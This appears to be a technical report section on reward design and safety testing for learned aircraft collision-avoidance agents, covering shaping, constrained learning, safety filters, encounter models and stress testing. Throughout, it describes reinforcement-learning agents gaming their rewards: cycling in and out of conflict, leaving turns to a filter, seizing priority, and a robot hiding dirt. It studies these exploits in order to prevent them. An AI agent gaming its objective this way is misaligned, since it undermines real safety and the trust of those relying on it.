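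## Which designs remove the incentive to game avoidance?

Most of these exploits depend on rewarding something other than the distance at which the aircraft finally pass, such as a resolved conflict or a better prediction. Designers can remove those rewards or arrange them so that they cancel over a cycle. They can also set a limit on separation instead of weighting it in the reward, or let a separate program overrule the agent. Each remedy leaves some exploits open, so designers usually need more than one.

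### Charging for the outcome

An outcome score depends on d_min, the smallest distance the two aircraft actually reach. One version charges 1 − d_min/R once per encounter if d_min is below the separation minimum R, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent also loses 0.1 points for each change of velocity and earns nothing for resolving a conflict. With R = 1,219 m, the behaviours from the running encounter then cost:

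| Behaviour | d_min | Distance charge | Turn charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 392 m | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Turn for two seconds, then turn back | 447 m | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Turn away, rejoin the route after the pass | 1,219 m | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Switch in and out of conflict nine times | 1,222 m | 0 | 1.8 | 1.80 |

The switching agent earned 7.2 points when each resolved conflict brought a bonus, but under this design it only loses points. Crossing the circle faster doesn't help either, because the penalty no longer depends on time spent inside. The two-second turn slightly increases the passing distance, so it would score higher than holding course if the weight on separation were ten times as large. But the lasting turn would then outscore both by more than 6 points.

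The main drawback, as with the fixed penalty, is late feedback, because the final penalty isn't known until the aircraft have passed. The agent also gets the same score for a careful turn as for holding course while the intruder happens to turn away.

An aircraft can still avoid the separation penalty by leaving the busy airspace, so the reward needs another term to keep it on its route. Carvell and colleagues subtract 1 − exp(−(x/6)²) at each step, where x is the distance from the route's centreline in nautical miles. This penalty is only 0.007 for a detour of half a nautical mile, but rises to 0.22 at 3 nautical miles and 0.94 at the sector boundary, 10 nautical miles out. An aircraft that slows down on its route avoids this penalty, so the reward also needs a time penalty or an arrival bonus.

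### Potential-based shaping

Designers can give earlier feedback without paying for cycles if they use a potential, Φ, which assigns one number to every state. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If γ = 1, the extra reward over n steps is

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The middle terms cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A cycle ends in the state where it began, so sₙ = s₀ and the total is zero.

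This also fixes the bonus for resolved conflicts. Let Φ be −1 while the software predicts a conflict and 0 otherwise. The agent still gains a point when a conflict disappears, but it loses one when a conflict appears, so switching back and forth earns nothing, even before subtracting the penalties for turning.

With discounting, the terms cancel in the same way, because each step adds γᵏ⁺¹Φ(sₖ₊₁) and the next step subtracts it:

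F₀ + γF₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Fₙ₋₁ = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

With discounting, the shaping rewards over a cycle can add up to a small nonzero total. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the theorem guarantees only that no policy can raise its total by looping, not that a cycle's shaping reward is zero. Suppose Φ is the predicted miss distance in metres and γ = 0.99. An agent that swings the miss distance from 392 to 800 m and back in two steps receives 400 and then −411.9, which adds up to −7.8 after discounting. An agent that stays at 392 m for the same two steps also receives −7.8.

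When a flight ends, the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), can favor one ending over another. Suppose Φ is 1 in empty airspace and 0.2 near a busy destination. Without discounting, an aircraft that ended its flight by leaving the area would keep 0.8 points more than one that arrived. The usual solution is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step takes back the potential added by the step before it, but no step follows the last one to take back what it added. If flights never end, Φ only needs to be bounded, because γⁿ shrinks to zero.

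The shaping then adds −Φ(s₀) to the total for every policy, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as Ng and colleagues proved. They also proved that, without knowing more about the task, a designer can't guarantee this for any other kind of addition.

Under the theorem, shaping preserves the optimum of the base reward, even if that optimum is bad. If the base reward gives points for resolved conflicts, the agent still gains by creating them. If the base reward contains no separation penalty, shaping can't supply one. Suppose Φ is −(1 − d/R) inside the circle and 0 outside. In the running encounter, the agent loses 0.68 points as the intruder approaches and, without discounting, regains them all as the intruder leaves. The shaping terms would also add up to zero for a direct hit that didn't end the flight.

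The guarantee also applies only to optimal policies. In practice nearly every trained policy is suboptimal, so the choice of potential can still affect how the aircraft fly.

Bahrpeyma similarly reports that shaping preserves the equilibria when several aircraft learn at once. An equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no aircraft can gain by changing its policy alone. In the earlier game of chicken, shaping therefore preserves the equilibrium in which both aircraft hold course in about 20% of encounters.

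### A shaped controller in simulation

*An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (Mollinga and van Hoof, 2020) used this kind of shaping for a simulated air traffic controller. Every 5 s, the controller could tell each aircraft to climb or descend 100 m, turn 5°, change speed by 5 knots or do nothing. The simulator created aircraft in pairs that would crash if the controller did nothing.

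The base reward gave an aircraft 1 point for being at its desired altitude, speed and heading. It subtracted 1 point if another aircraft was inside a cylinder around it, called the penalty area, and 100 for a crash. With a neighbour in the penalty area, the potential was

Φ = −b + |c₁x + c₂y| + |c₂y − c₁x|

where x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances to the nearest aircraft, and b, c₁ and c₂ are constants. Mollinga and van Hoof describe this as rewarding an increase in either distance. But the two absolute values add up to twice the larger of c₁x and c₂y, so the formula is a rescaled version of the cylindrical norm, and only an increase in the larger term raises it. If the constants followed the usual 5-nautical-mile and 1,000-ft minimums, an aircraft 3 nautical miles from a neighbour at the same height would get no shaping reward for the first 600 ft of a climb.

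The controller then handled a simulated day of about 1,300 flights in a circle 300 km across. The table gives medians over 25 runs for the better of two network designs.

| Measure | Normal traffic | 1.5 times normal |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per day | 0 | 1 |
| Potential conflicts solved | 89.8% | 88.1% |
| Average delay | 5.3 s | 5.6 s |
| Unnecessary manoeuvres per aircraft | 64.5 | 67.7 |
| Aircraft leaving at the desired altitude, speed and heading | 75.5% | 72.2% |

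Even the longest straight crossing allows fewer than 300 decisions, so at least a fifth of the instructions an aircraft could receive were unnecessary. Many came from aircraft repeatedly climbing and descending. An aircraft climbed until its neighbour was outside the penalty area, descended towards its desired altitude until the neighbour was inside the area again, and then climbed once more. Mollinga and van Hoof attribute this to the network's inputs, which indicated that a neighbour was near but not exactly how far away it was.

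The base reward probably contributed, because it included no penalty for manoeuvring. Shaping would not have corrected this, since it doesn't change which policy is optimal under the base reward. The study included no controller trained without shaping, so it doesn't show how much shaping helped.

### Comparing with the original flight plan

A score can also credit the agent for the difference it made:

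credit = shortfall on the planned path − shortfall on the path flown

Here the shortfall is 1 − d_min/R, or 0 outside the separation minimum. The comparison helps because encounters differ in difficulty. An agent that turns a direct collision course into a pass at 600 m has a shortfall of 0.51 but a credit of 0.49. An agent that turns a planned pass at 1,219 m into one at 1,000 m has a smaller shortfall, 0.18, but its credit is −0.18 because it made the encounter worse.

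The planned path has to come from the flight plan as it was before the agent acted. Suppose the plan takes the ownship past an intruder at 1,300 m, so no avoidance is necessary. The agent could turn towards the intruder until the predicted closest approach is 392 m, then turn back and pass at 1,300 m.

| Baseline | Planned shortfall | Flown shortfall | Turn charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.20 |
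| Recomputed after the first turn | 0.68 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.48 |

With the recomputed baseline, the agent receives 0.68 points for undoing its own harm, and it can repeat this with the next intruder. If a human controller changes the route for some other reason, the new route can become the baseline, but a route the agent chose should not.

The original plan is fixed before the agent acts, so subtracting its shortfall shifts every policy's score for that encounter by the same amount and leaves the best policy the same as under plain outcome scoring. This baseline makes scores from easy and hard encounters comparable, which can speed up training, but it doesn't remove any further incentive to game avoidance. The program must also allow negative credit, because if it replaced negative values with zero, the agent could turn a safe pass into a near miss without penalty.

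Calculating the baseline requires simulating each encounter twice, with the same random behaviour from the intruder. If the intruder also avoids traffic, it should do so in both simulations, so that the ownship gets no credit for separation the intruder would have added anyway.

Mollinga and van Hoof use a simple, related measure of solved conflicts. It counts each pair of aircraft that the simulator set on a collision course as one potential conflict, so the controller can't inflate the count by creating conflicts of its own.

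### A limit instead of a weight

A designer may find it easier to say how often aircraft may lose separation than how many points a loss is worth. Constrained learning uses such a limit directly:

maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ B

J_R is the expected reward for the task, J_C the expected number of losses of separation per flight and B the budget. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a study of constrained learning with several agents, gives the standard way to train for this. It combines the two quantities in a Lagrangian,

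L = J_R − λ(J_C − B)

The multiplier λ is the price of a loss of separation. Training improves the policy at the current price, then adjusts the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − B))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the budget is 0.02 losses per flight, η is 50 and λ starts at 1. The last column assumes that a manoeuvre costs 0.1 points and prevents the loss for certain.

| Update | Measured losses per flight | New λ | Risk worth one manoeuvre |
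|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 6.5 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 6.5 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 6.0 | 1.7% |

The penalty weight rises while the aircraft exceed the limit and falls when they are safer than required. The designer no longer has to guess the weight, but the agent has no reason to be safer than the limit requires. The limit also applies to the average across flights, so a policy can meet it with many safe flights and a few very dangerous ones.

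Rare events make updates to the multiplier erratic. If the limit is one NMAC in 100,000 flights and the program measures 1,000 flights at a time, a policy exactly at the limit will have no NMACs in about 99% of batches. The multiplier then drifts down for a long time and jumps when an NMAC occurs. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) note in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* that training with a learned multiplier is often unstable in practice.

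*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a high enough multiplier makes a cost above the limit fall with each update until the policy meets the limit. That work concerns single-drone navigation. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a learned multiplier for separation between aircraft, so its value there is still inferred from other tasks.

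Replacing a weight with a limit doesn't fix a badly chosen cost. If J_C counts predicted conflicts at checks 6 s apart, an agent can still stay within the limit by flying a better course only at the checks.

### Constrained learning against a known exploit

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested a related method on an agent that gamed its reward. A simulated robot moved around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and the sensor that set its reward registered both the same way. When trained on the sensor alone, the robot covered two dirty cells and delivered no dirt to the bin.

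Osei then subtracted 2 points whenever the robot covered dirt or was still carrying some when the episode ended. The new robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. In this small world, the sensor's gain always equals deliveries plus penalised events, so a hard limit on penalised events would guarantee a minimum number of deliveries for any given sensor gain.

The experiment is weaker evidence for constrained learning than it may seem. The multiplier stayed at 2 throughout, so the method was an ordinary weighted penalty. Half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which may account for much of the improvement. Both robots also trained and ran on a single layout. Osei describes the final policy as free of both exploits, but the results list one penalised event. The robot covered nothing, so it must have ended the episode with dirt it never delivered.

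The penalty also worked only because Osei knew which behaviour to penalise. An aircraft designer could penalise each conflict the agent creates, but that would not stop an exploit nobody had thought of.

### Safety filters

A safety filter is a separate program that checks each action before the aircraft carries it out. It allows safe actions and replaces unsafe ones with the closest safe action. A good filter limits what an agent can do no matter how flawed the reward is. The agent might still try to turn back into a conflict after two seconds, but the filter would replace that turn with a safe action.

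A filter also creates a new way to game avoidance. If the manoeuvre penalty applies only to actions the agent chooses, the agent may score best by flying straight at every intruder and letting the filter turn the aircraft. The aircraft would then turn late, when it needs a larger change of velocity. In the running example, waiting ten seconds raises the required change from 27 to 41 m/s. The separation penalty doesn't discourage this, because the filter prevents the loss of separation.

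The agent should therefore lose points when the filter steps in. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the distance between the two actions:

reward = r − |a − a_safe|

If the action is a velocity change in units of 100 m/s, the agent loses 0.41 points when it leaves the late turn to the filter. It loses 0.2 in the earlier example by turning away early and rejoining the route, so it has a reason to act before the filter does. The program has to record both the action the agent proposed and the one the aircraft flew, or training will credit the agent with the filter's decision.

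There are other reasons to discourage overrides. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), frequent overrides create a mismatch between the actions used to improve the policy and those the system carries out. A policy trained behind a filter also doesn't inherit the filter's guarantee, so the filter has to stay on in service, according to *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026).

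The best penalty size varies between tasks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), only the larger penalties gave stable training and fewer interventions for a simulated quadrotor. In a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, a small penalty worked best.

In theory, the charge may be unnecessary. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a filter can reach the best safe policy without handling safety itself, provided the filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary. A filter for real traffic can't be guaranteed to prevent every violation, since it relies on uncertain positions and on what other aircraft will do, so the charge is a sensible precaution.

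### When no action is safe

Sometimes every available action breaks the filter's rule. Five seconds before closest approach in the running encounter, an ownship that can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² can move only about 62 m. That could widen the pass from 392 m to roughly 454 m, still well inside the 1,219 m circle. A filter that stopped intervening at this point would leave the pass at 392 m or allow an action that made it closer.

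When no action is safe, filters usually choose the least bad one. The filter in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) picks the action that violates the rule least. The learned filter in *FAITH* (2026) balances safety, which it weights heavily, against staying close to the proposed action, so it returns an action even when none is acceptable. A filter like this should also report that it found no safe action, because the rest of the software may otherwise treat its output as safe. In training, the agent should be penalized for reaching a state with no safe action, because by then its choice of action makes little difference.

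A third aircraft can remove the last safe action even when every pair looks safe. In an example from Choi and colleagues with three air taxis, each pair could avoid a collision if it were alone, but the turn that avoids one neighbour takes the aircraft too close to the other. A filter that checks only pairs doesn't detect this conflict until no safe action is left.

To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculated how close a neighbour has to be before its worst possible behaviour could force a loss of separation. For a safety distance of 2,200 ft, that range was 4,600 ft. An aircraft can handle one neighbour inside it, so they penalise the aircraft only when two or more are there. The penalty grows as the neighbours come closer and approach faster. They also left the filter off for the first half of training, so that the agent could learn its task before the filter restricted it.

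They compared three training methods in two simulated scenarios over the San Francisco Bay Area, with a minimum separation of 1,500 ft. They measured near collisions as the share of recorded moments when aircraft were closer than that.

| Training | Travel time, merging | Near collisions, merging | Travel time, crossing | Near collisions, crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or safety penalty | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 987.4 s | 0.058% |
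| Filter only | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 780.5 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 660.8 s | 0.056% |

Training with the filter alone more than doubled near collisions where the two routes crossed. Adding the penalty brought them back down to the level seen with neither, and flights took a third less time. The clear safety gain was in the merging scenario. With only 25 test runs per method, small differences in such rare events mean little.

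In tests with small drones, Choi and colleagues also tried penalizing filter interventions. Their own penalty did best in most comparisons, especially with more aircraft, perhaps because it discourages crowded situations before the filter has to act.

### Correcting what the agent sees

Giving a good policy more cautious information can be more useful than overriding its actions. Zongo and Wei tested both methods in simulations, each with about 65 delivery drones that could only change speed. An adversary distorted the satellite-navigation data so that other drones seemed farther away and less threatening. Both methods computed the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the data. One then used this worst case to check and replace the policy's actions, while the other gave it to the policy as its input.

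Replacing actions barely changed the number of NMACs (defined in the study as passes within 100 m), while correcting the input reduced the average from 0.24 to 0.02 per run. The filter failed even though actions that were safe by its own rule were nearly always available. Zongo and Wei think it failed because it checked only one second ahead and so interrupted the sequences of speed changes that the policy had learned to resolve a conflict over many steps.

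With accurate navigation data, the corrected input raised NMACs from 0.02 to 0.08 per run, because the drones reacted to dangers that weren't there. It also depends on a policy that already avoids traffic well, so an agent that has learned to game its reward would still do so with the corrected input. Action filters can offer a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy, and that may matter more to a regulator than the corrected input's better average.

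### Right of way and coordinated manoeuvres

TCAS and ACAS X use a fixed rule to settle which of two aircraft should turn, which no filter or penalty on one aircraft does. Katz and colleagues explain that the aircraft with the lower transponder address becomes the leader and chooses first. It then sends the other aircraft a restriction such as "Do Not Climb", and ACAS X adds a large penalty to every action that would break it. In the game of chicken, such a rule lets both aircraft predict the same outcome.

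Vertical coordination is simple because one aircraft should go up and the other down. Horizontal coordination depends on the geometry. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, for example both to their right, but when one is overtaking the other, they should turn opposite ways. In a crossing, the best combination is less clear. ACAS Xu uses a separate optimised table to choose the coordination message.

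Katz and colleagues report estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and follow its advice. The larger reduction comes from the second aircraft manoeuvring as well as from coordination. It also depends on both pilots complying. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory, and the two aircraft collided.

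Setting each aircraft's penalty by right of way can also settle which one turns. In the earlier game, an aircraft lost 10 points for a detour, and each aircraft lost 22.6 for a loss of separation. If the aircraft with priority instead loses only 5 points for a loss of separation, it does better by holding course whatever the other does. The aircraft that must yield then does better by turning, which leaves only one stable outcome. A much larger penalty for an NMAC, applied to both aircraft, still gives the one with priority a reason to turn if the other fails to yield. The agent can learn this only if some intruders in training break the rules and its inputs show which aircraft has priority.

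A priority rule can be gamed if an agent can change who has priority. In the simulation by Sharifi and colleagues, each drone sees only the intruders that will reach the next bottleneck before it does, so only the later drone can react. A drone that expects to arrive second by a narrow margin could speed up, arrive first and leave the avoidance to the other. The study doesn't report this behaviour. A designer can prevent it by fixing priority when the aircraft first detect each other, or by basing it on something a manoeuvre can't change, as TCAS does with the transponder address.

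## How can one tell whether the aircraft are really safer?

A fair test of safety needs measures that the training didn't use, because an agent that keeps switching in and out of conflict may earn more training reward than one that holds a safe course. The test also needs enough simulated traffic to catch failures that may happen only once in a million flight hours.

### What to report beside the reward

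No single measure is enough to show that the aircraft are safer. An agent can avoid every near mid-air collision (NMAC) by never taking off, and the average separation can be wide even if a few aircraft pass 50 ft apart.

| Measure | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|
| Realised minimum separation, as a distribution | A few very close passes, or needlessly wide ones |
| NMACs per flight hour | Risk over whole flights, including encounters the agent brings about |
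| Risk ratio | Little or no benefit in a fixed set of encounters |
| Unresolved and induced collisions, counted separately | Harm that the system itself causes |
| Manoeuvres per flight hour | Needless turns and turning back and forth |
| Delay or extra distance | Holding, hovering and long detours |
| Conflicts created with third aircraft | Danger passed on to other traffic |

Very wide passes matter because they can create new conflicts with other aircraft. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023), from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, simulated TCAS and a development version of ACAS Xa, the ACAS X variant for airliners. On straight paths that would have led to an NMAC, ACAS Xa left an average of 1,079 ft of vertical separation, compared with 870 ft for TCAS. In 3.3% of cases, ACAS Xa left more than 2,000 ft, enough to risk such a conflict.

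A later NLR paper, Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, gives a good reason to measure delay. It simulates two drones flying at the same speed on courses that cross at 45°. The remote pilot of one drone follows guidance on staying well clear from ACAS Xu, the version for large drones. Whenever the guidance allows, the pilot turns back towards the planned route, meets the same conflict and turns away again. The drone never gets past the other one. The two stay at least 1.4 km apart, so the encounter would count as a success if only NMACs were measured.

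When the courses crossed at 90°, the drone did get past, but it flew 5.1 km further than planned if the pilot took 12 s to respond and 3.7 km further if the pilot took 1 s.

### Equal risk ratios, unequal harm

Testers run every encounter twice, once with the avoidance system and once without it, to separate unresolved from induced collisions. Suppose they test two systems in the same 10,000 encounters, 100 of which end in an NMAC without avoidance.

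| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs without the system | 100 | 100 |
| Prevented | 82 | 95 |
| Unresolved | 18 | 5 |
| Induced | 2 | 15 |
| NMACs with the system | 20 | 20 |
| Risk ratio | 0.20 | 0.20 |

System B is better at preventing NMACs but turns 15 safe passes into NMACs, so its risk ratio depends more on how many safe passes the test contains. If the airspace had twice as many safe passes and the same 100 NMACs, system A would induce 4 NMACs and have a risk ratio of 0.22, while system B would induce 30 and have a risk ratio of 0.35.

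This problem also affects real systems. In Amazon's test of two escape directions, most of the difference came from induced collisions. Stroeve found a similar trade-off in encounters with both turns and changes of vertical speed. Of 100,000 encounters that would have ended in an NMAC, TCAS left 393 unresolved and ACAS Xa left 343. Of 100,000 that would have passed just outside NMAC range, TCAS induced 34 NMACs and ACAS Xa induced 49.

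At these rates, ACAS Xa has fewer NMACs overall only if such near passes are less than about 3.4 times as common as NMAC encounters. Stroeve drew the encounters evenly from chosen ranges instead of matching real traffic, so we can't tell from the study whether the ratio in a real airspace is below 3.4. On straight paths, which are far more common in practice, neither system induced any NMACs.

### From radar tracks to simulated encounters

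Testers need a realistic mix of encounters, and they usually get it from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. Katz and colleagues describe how engineers build one from radar data:

1. They search the radar tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close.
2. They extract variables such as altitude, speed, turn rate, climb rate and miss distance.
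3. They fit a Bayesian network, which records how the variables depend on each other. Higher aircraft tend to fly faster, for example, so the model shouldn't choose altitude and speed separately.
4. They fit a second network for how turn rate, climb rate and speed change from one moment to the next.

The simulator draws a starting situation from the first network and uses the second to continue the flight. If air traffic control is involved, the model generates both aircraft's paths together, because a controller's instructions link their movements. If both aircraft are flying by eye without a controller's help, it can generate each path independently.

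*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) used a model built from nine months of US radar data, covering 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. Aircraft in this model could change their turn or climb rate at any time, whereas earlier models allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre per encounter.

### Why rare events need weighted sampling

Even a large simulation contains few failures if it copies real traffic exactly. In the US model, about 0.3% of encounters lead to an NMAC without TCAS, and TCAS on both aircraft prevents more than 98% of those. Half a million ordinary encounters with TCAS on both aircraft would contain only about 25 NMACs, and chance could easily shift that count by a fifth.

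Importance sampling solves this by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and giving each one a smaller weight:

weight = probability in real traffic ÷ probability in the simulation

Suppose close encounters make up 1% of real traffic but half of a simulation with 10,000 encounters. Each close encounter has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and every other one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 400 close encounters and one other encounter end in an NMAC, the weighted total is

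400 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98 ≈ 10

The estimated NMAC rate is therefore 0.1%. Without the weights it would be 4%, or 40 times too high.

The single NMAC outside the close group contributes a fifth of the total, so one more like it would noticeably change the result. This is a particular problem for a new agent, because Espindle and colleagues chose their sampling after a trial run with TCAS, in which most remaining NMACs came from encounters that were already close. In 95% of their simulated encounters, the planned horizontal miss distance was below 500 ft. An agent that turned wide, safe passes into NMACs would fail mostly in the traffic that such a test samples least. Testers should therefore choose the sampling again for each new system.

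### Situations that the model leaves out

An encounter model usually begins about a minute before closest approach, with both aircraft near each other, so it can't show whether the agent's earlier decisions brought them there. Suppose a policy halves the chance of an NMAC in each encounter but triples the number of encounters per flight hour, perhaps because it circles near a busy junction. Its risk ratio is 0.5, but NMACs per flight hour rise by 50%. To detect this, testers have to simulate whole flights, with the agent in control from departure to arrival.

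The radar data also describe only past traffic. According to Stroeve, ACAS Xu's developers had too few radar observations of drones, so they used models of crewed aircraft. If many aircraft use the same learned policy, they may produce situations that no radar has recorded, such as twenty drones slowing down at one crossing.

Most encounter models contain only two aircraft. Another MIT Lincoln Laboratory report found in archived radar data that encounters with several threatening aircraft were rarer than those with one, but more common than expected. The report extended the two-aircraft models to generate such encounters, because nobody had used encounter models to test how TCAS handles them.

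Espindle and colleagues replayed recorded encounters near Boston, including the surrounding traffic, to test how a change that made more pilots level off would affect third aircraft. The change created no new TCAS alerts with third aircraft, but the simulator could reproduce only about a quarter of the recorded encounters.

### Where the 8-fold and 62-fold estimates come from

Espindle and colleagues simulated 500,000 weighted encounters with TCAS version 7.0. They found risk ratios of 12.46% with TCAS on one aircraft and 1.61% with it on both, which means it cut collision risk about 8-fold and 62-fold, respectively. They also compared the results with earlier ones from a European encounter model.

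| Situation | US model | European model |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft has TCAS | 12.46% (8-fold) | 23.1% (4-fold) |
| Both have TCAS and both pilots respond | 1.61% (62-fold) | 2.0% (50-fold) |
| Both have TCAS but one pilot ignores it | 9.85% (10-fold) | 23.1% (4-fold) |

The figures depend on several assumptions:

- The study counted NMACs. The reduction in collisions is the same only if TCAS prevents very close and wider passes equally well.
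- A responding pilot always reacts after 5 s and accelerates at a quarter of gravity.
- An intruder without TCAS still has a transponder that reports its altitude.
- Each encounter involves two aircraft. The filter that selected the radar data looked for encounters that TCAS should be able to resolve.

The European encounters were harder because more aircraft were climbing or descending, which makes their future height more difficult for TCAS to estimate. In the US model, 60% to 75% of aircraft flew level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European model.

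But airspace with a lower risk ratio can still be less safe. Encounters were about seven times as frequent in the US model as in the European one. With TCAS on both aircraft and full compliance, the figures imply one NMAC per 1.2 million flight hours in the US and one per 7.8 million in Europe.

The assumption that pilots respond matters most. Stroeve cites an analysis of 80,955 encounters near large US airports, in which pilots followed 62% of initial instructions to climb or descend. Suppose each pilot independently responds 62% of the time, and the risk is unchanged when neither does. Both then respond in 38.4% of encounters, one in 47.1% and neither in 14.4%, so the risk ratio is

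0.384 × 1.61% + 0.471 × 9.85% + 0.144 × 100% ≈ 19.7%

That is a 5-fold reduction instead of a 62-fold one. With a response rate of 90%, the reduction would be about 25-fold. The 5-fold figure is probably too pessimistic, because pilots often ignore an instruction when they can see the other aircraft. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, this was the most common reason for not following an instruction.

An autonomous aircraft can follow every instruction itself, but it will still meet crewed aircraft whose pilots may not.

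### What NLR found when it added sensor errors

Official studies of TCAS and ACAS X have usually simulated each encounter once, with perfect sensors, and then added a random error to the final vertical distance to allow for altimeter errors. This assumes that an altimeter error changes the measured distance but not the instructions the pilots receive.

Stroeve tested that assumption by adding the errors to the simulation. Each set had 50,000 encounters that would end in an NMAC without avoidance, and the simulator ran each encounter 20 times with different errors. The table shows how many NMACs remained per 100,000 encounters when both pilots always responded in the standard way.

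| Encounters | TCAS, conventional estimate | TCAS, errors simulated | ACAS Xa, conventional estimate | ACAS Xa, errors simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns only | 196 | 207 | 4 | 7 |
| Changes of vertical speed only | 163 | 176 | 132 | 159 |
| Both | 365 | 386 | 366 | 404 |

The conventional estimates were 5% to 7% too low for TCAS and 9% to 39% too low for ACAS Xa. The 39% is the least certain figure because it comes from the first row, where ACAS Xa had very few NMACs. On straight paths, both methods gave almost zero.

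The conventional method fails because a small altitude error can change the whole sequence of TCAS instructions. In one encounter, only one pilot responded to TCAS. With one set of altitude errors, TCAS issued instructions to level off and then climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 ft apart vertically. With another set, it issued instructions to keep descending and then descend faster, and they passed 53 ft apart. The conventional method adds altimeter error only at the end, and no realistic error added then could turn the first result into the second.

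Varied pilot responses raised the number of NMACs further. When both pilots always responded but differed in how quickly and how strongly, TCAS had 13% to 30% more NMACs in the three groups with turns or changes of vertical speed. ACAS Xa's increase was larger, from a third more to six times as many, but it still had fewer NMACs than TCAS in two of the three groups. When one pilot didn't respond at all, NMACs in the hardest group rose about 8-fold for TCAS and 12-fold for ACAS Xa, increases much larger than the difference between the two systems.

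All of these encounters took place near 12,000 ft, and ACAS Xa couldn't use the satellite-based positions it is designed to accept, so the study is better evidence about how to test than about which system is safer. Stroeve also cites a European validation study from 2022 that found ACAS Xa 16% to 24% safer than TCAS when pilots complied, with about 60% fewer instructions.

### Tuning and testing with the same simulator

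Designers of ACAS X adjusted its penalties over many rounds of simulation. Stroeve warns that this closely links a system's tuning to its evaluation. If the simulator leaves out sensor errors, the designers may unknowingly choose penalties that work well only without them. A final test in the same simulator would not reveal this fault.

Stroeve suggests this may be one reason the conventional method underestimated NMACs more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. The study doesn't prove it, since it didn't include a version of ACAS Xa tuned with simulated errors. But the risk is familiar from machine learning, where developers keep test data separate from training data.

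Testing on new random encounters from the same encounter model helps only a little, because they share the model's assumptions. An independent test should also change the encounter model, the sensor errors and the pilots' behaviour. The designers should not tune against its results, because the test would gradually stop being independent.

### Searching for likely failures

Random simulation can take a long time to find an unusual failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a method that trains a second agent to find one. The paper applies the method to prototypes of ACAS X in encounters with two and three aircraft.

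*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a testing agent that tries to cause an NMAC. It does this by choosing the seeds, the starting numbers from which the simulator generates random sensor errors, aircraft movements and pilot responses. A run without an NMAC receives an infinite penalty. Otherwise, the score is the sum of the logarithms of each step's probability, so the agent is rewarded more for likelier failures. A failure that needs ten events with a 50% chance each scores 10 × ln 0.5 = −6.9, while one that needs a single one-in-a-million event scores −13.8.

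The team also ran a differential version, which looks for encounters that go wrong with one system but not with another. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS and gave the results to the developers while ACAS X was still in development.

Stroeve describes an NMAC with ACAS Xa that shows why such combinations are hard to guess. Two descending aircraft were turning, and ACAS Xa instructed the first to keep descending and the second to level off. With standard responses, they passed 659 ft apart vertically. If the second pilot did nothing, the system instructed the first to climb instead, and they passed 450 ft apart. But in one run the second pilot reacted slowly and had only just begun to level off when the system issued a new instruction to descend. The first aircraft was already climbing, so the late response ended in an NMAC, a worse outcome than when the second pilot did not respond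 at all.

Stress testing finds examples of failures but doesn't measure how often they happen. Even a long list of failures may consist of events that almost never happen, and a search that finds none may have missed some.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every case within a model. Checking the ACAS X table directly isn't practical. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) counts more than 29 million regions in the core table, which produce at least half a trillion cases. Researchers instead prove which instructions are safe in a simpler model of the aircraft's motion.

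*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the main theorem. Let L be the condition that an instruction will keep the aircraft apart without any further instruction. If L holds at the start and every new instruction satisfies it, the aircraft never collide, however many times the system changes its advice.

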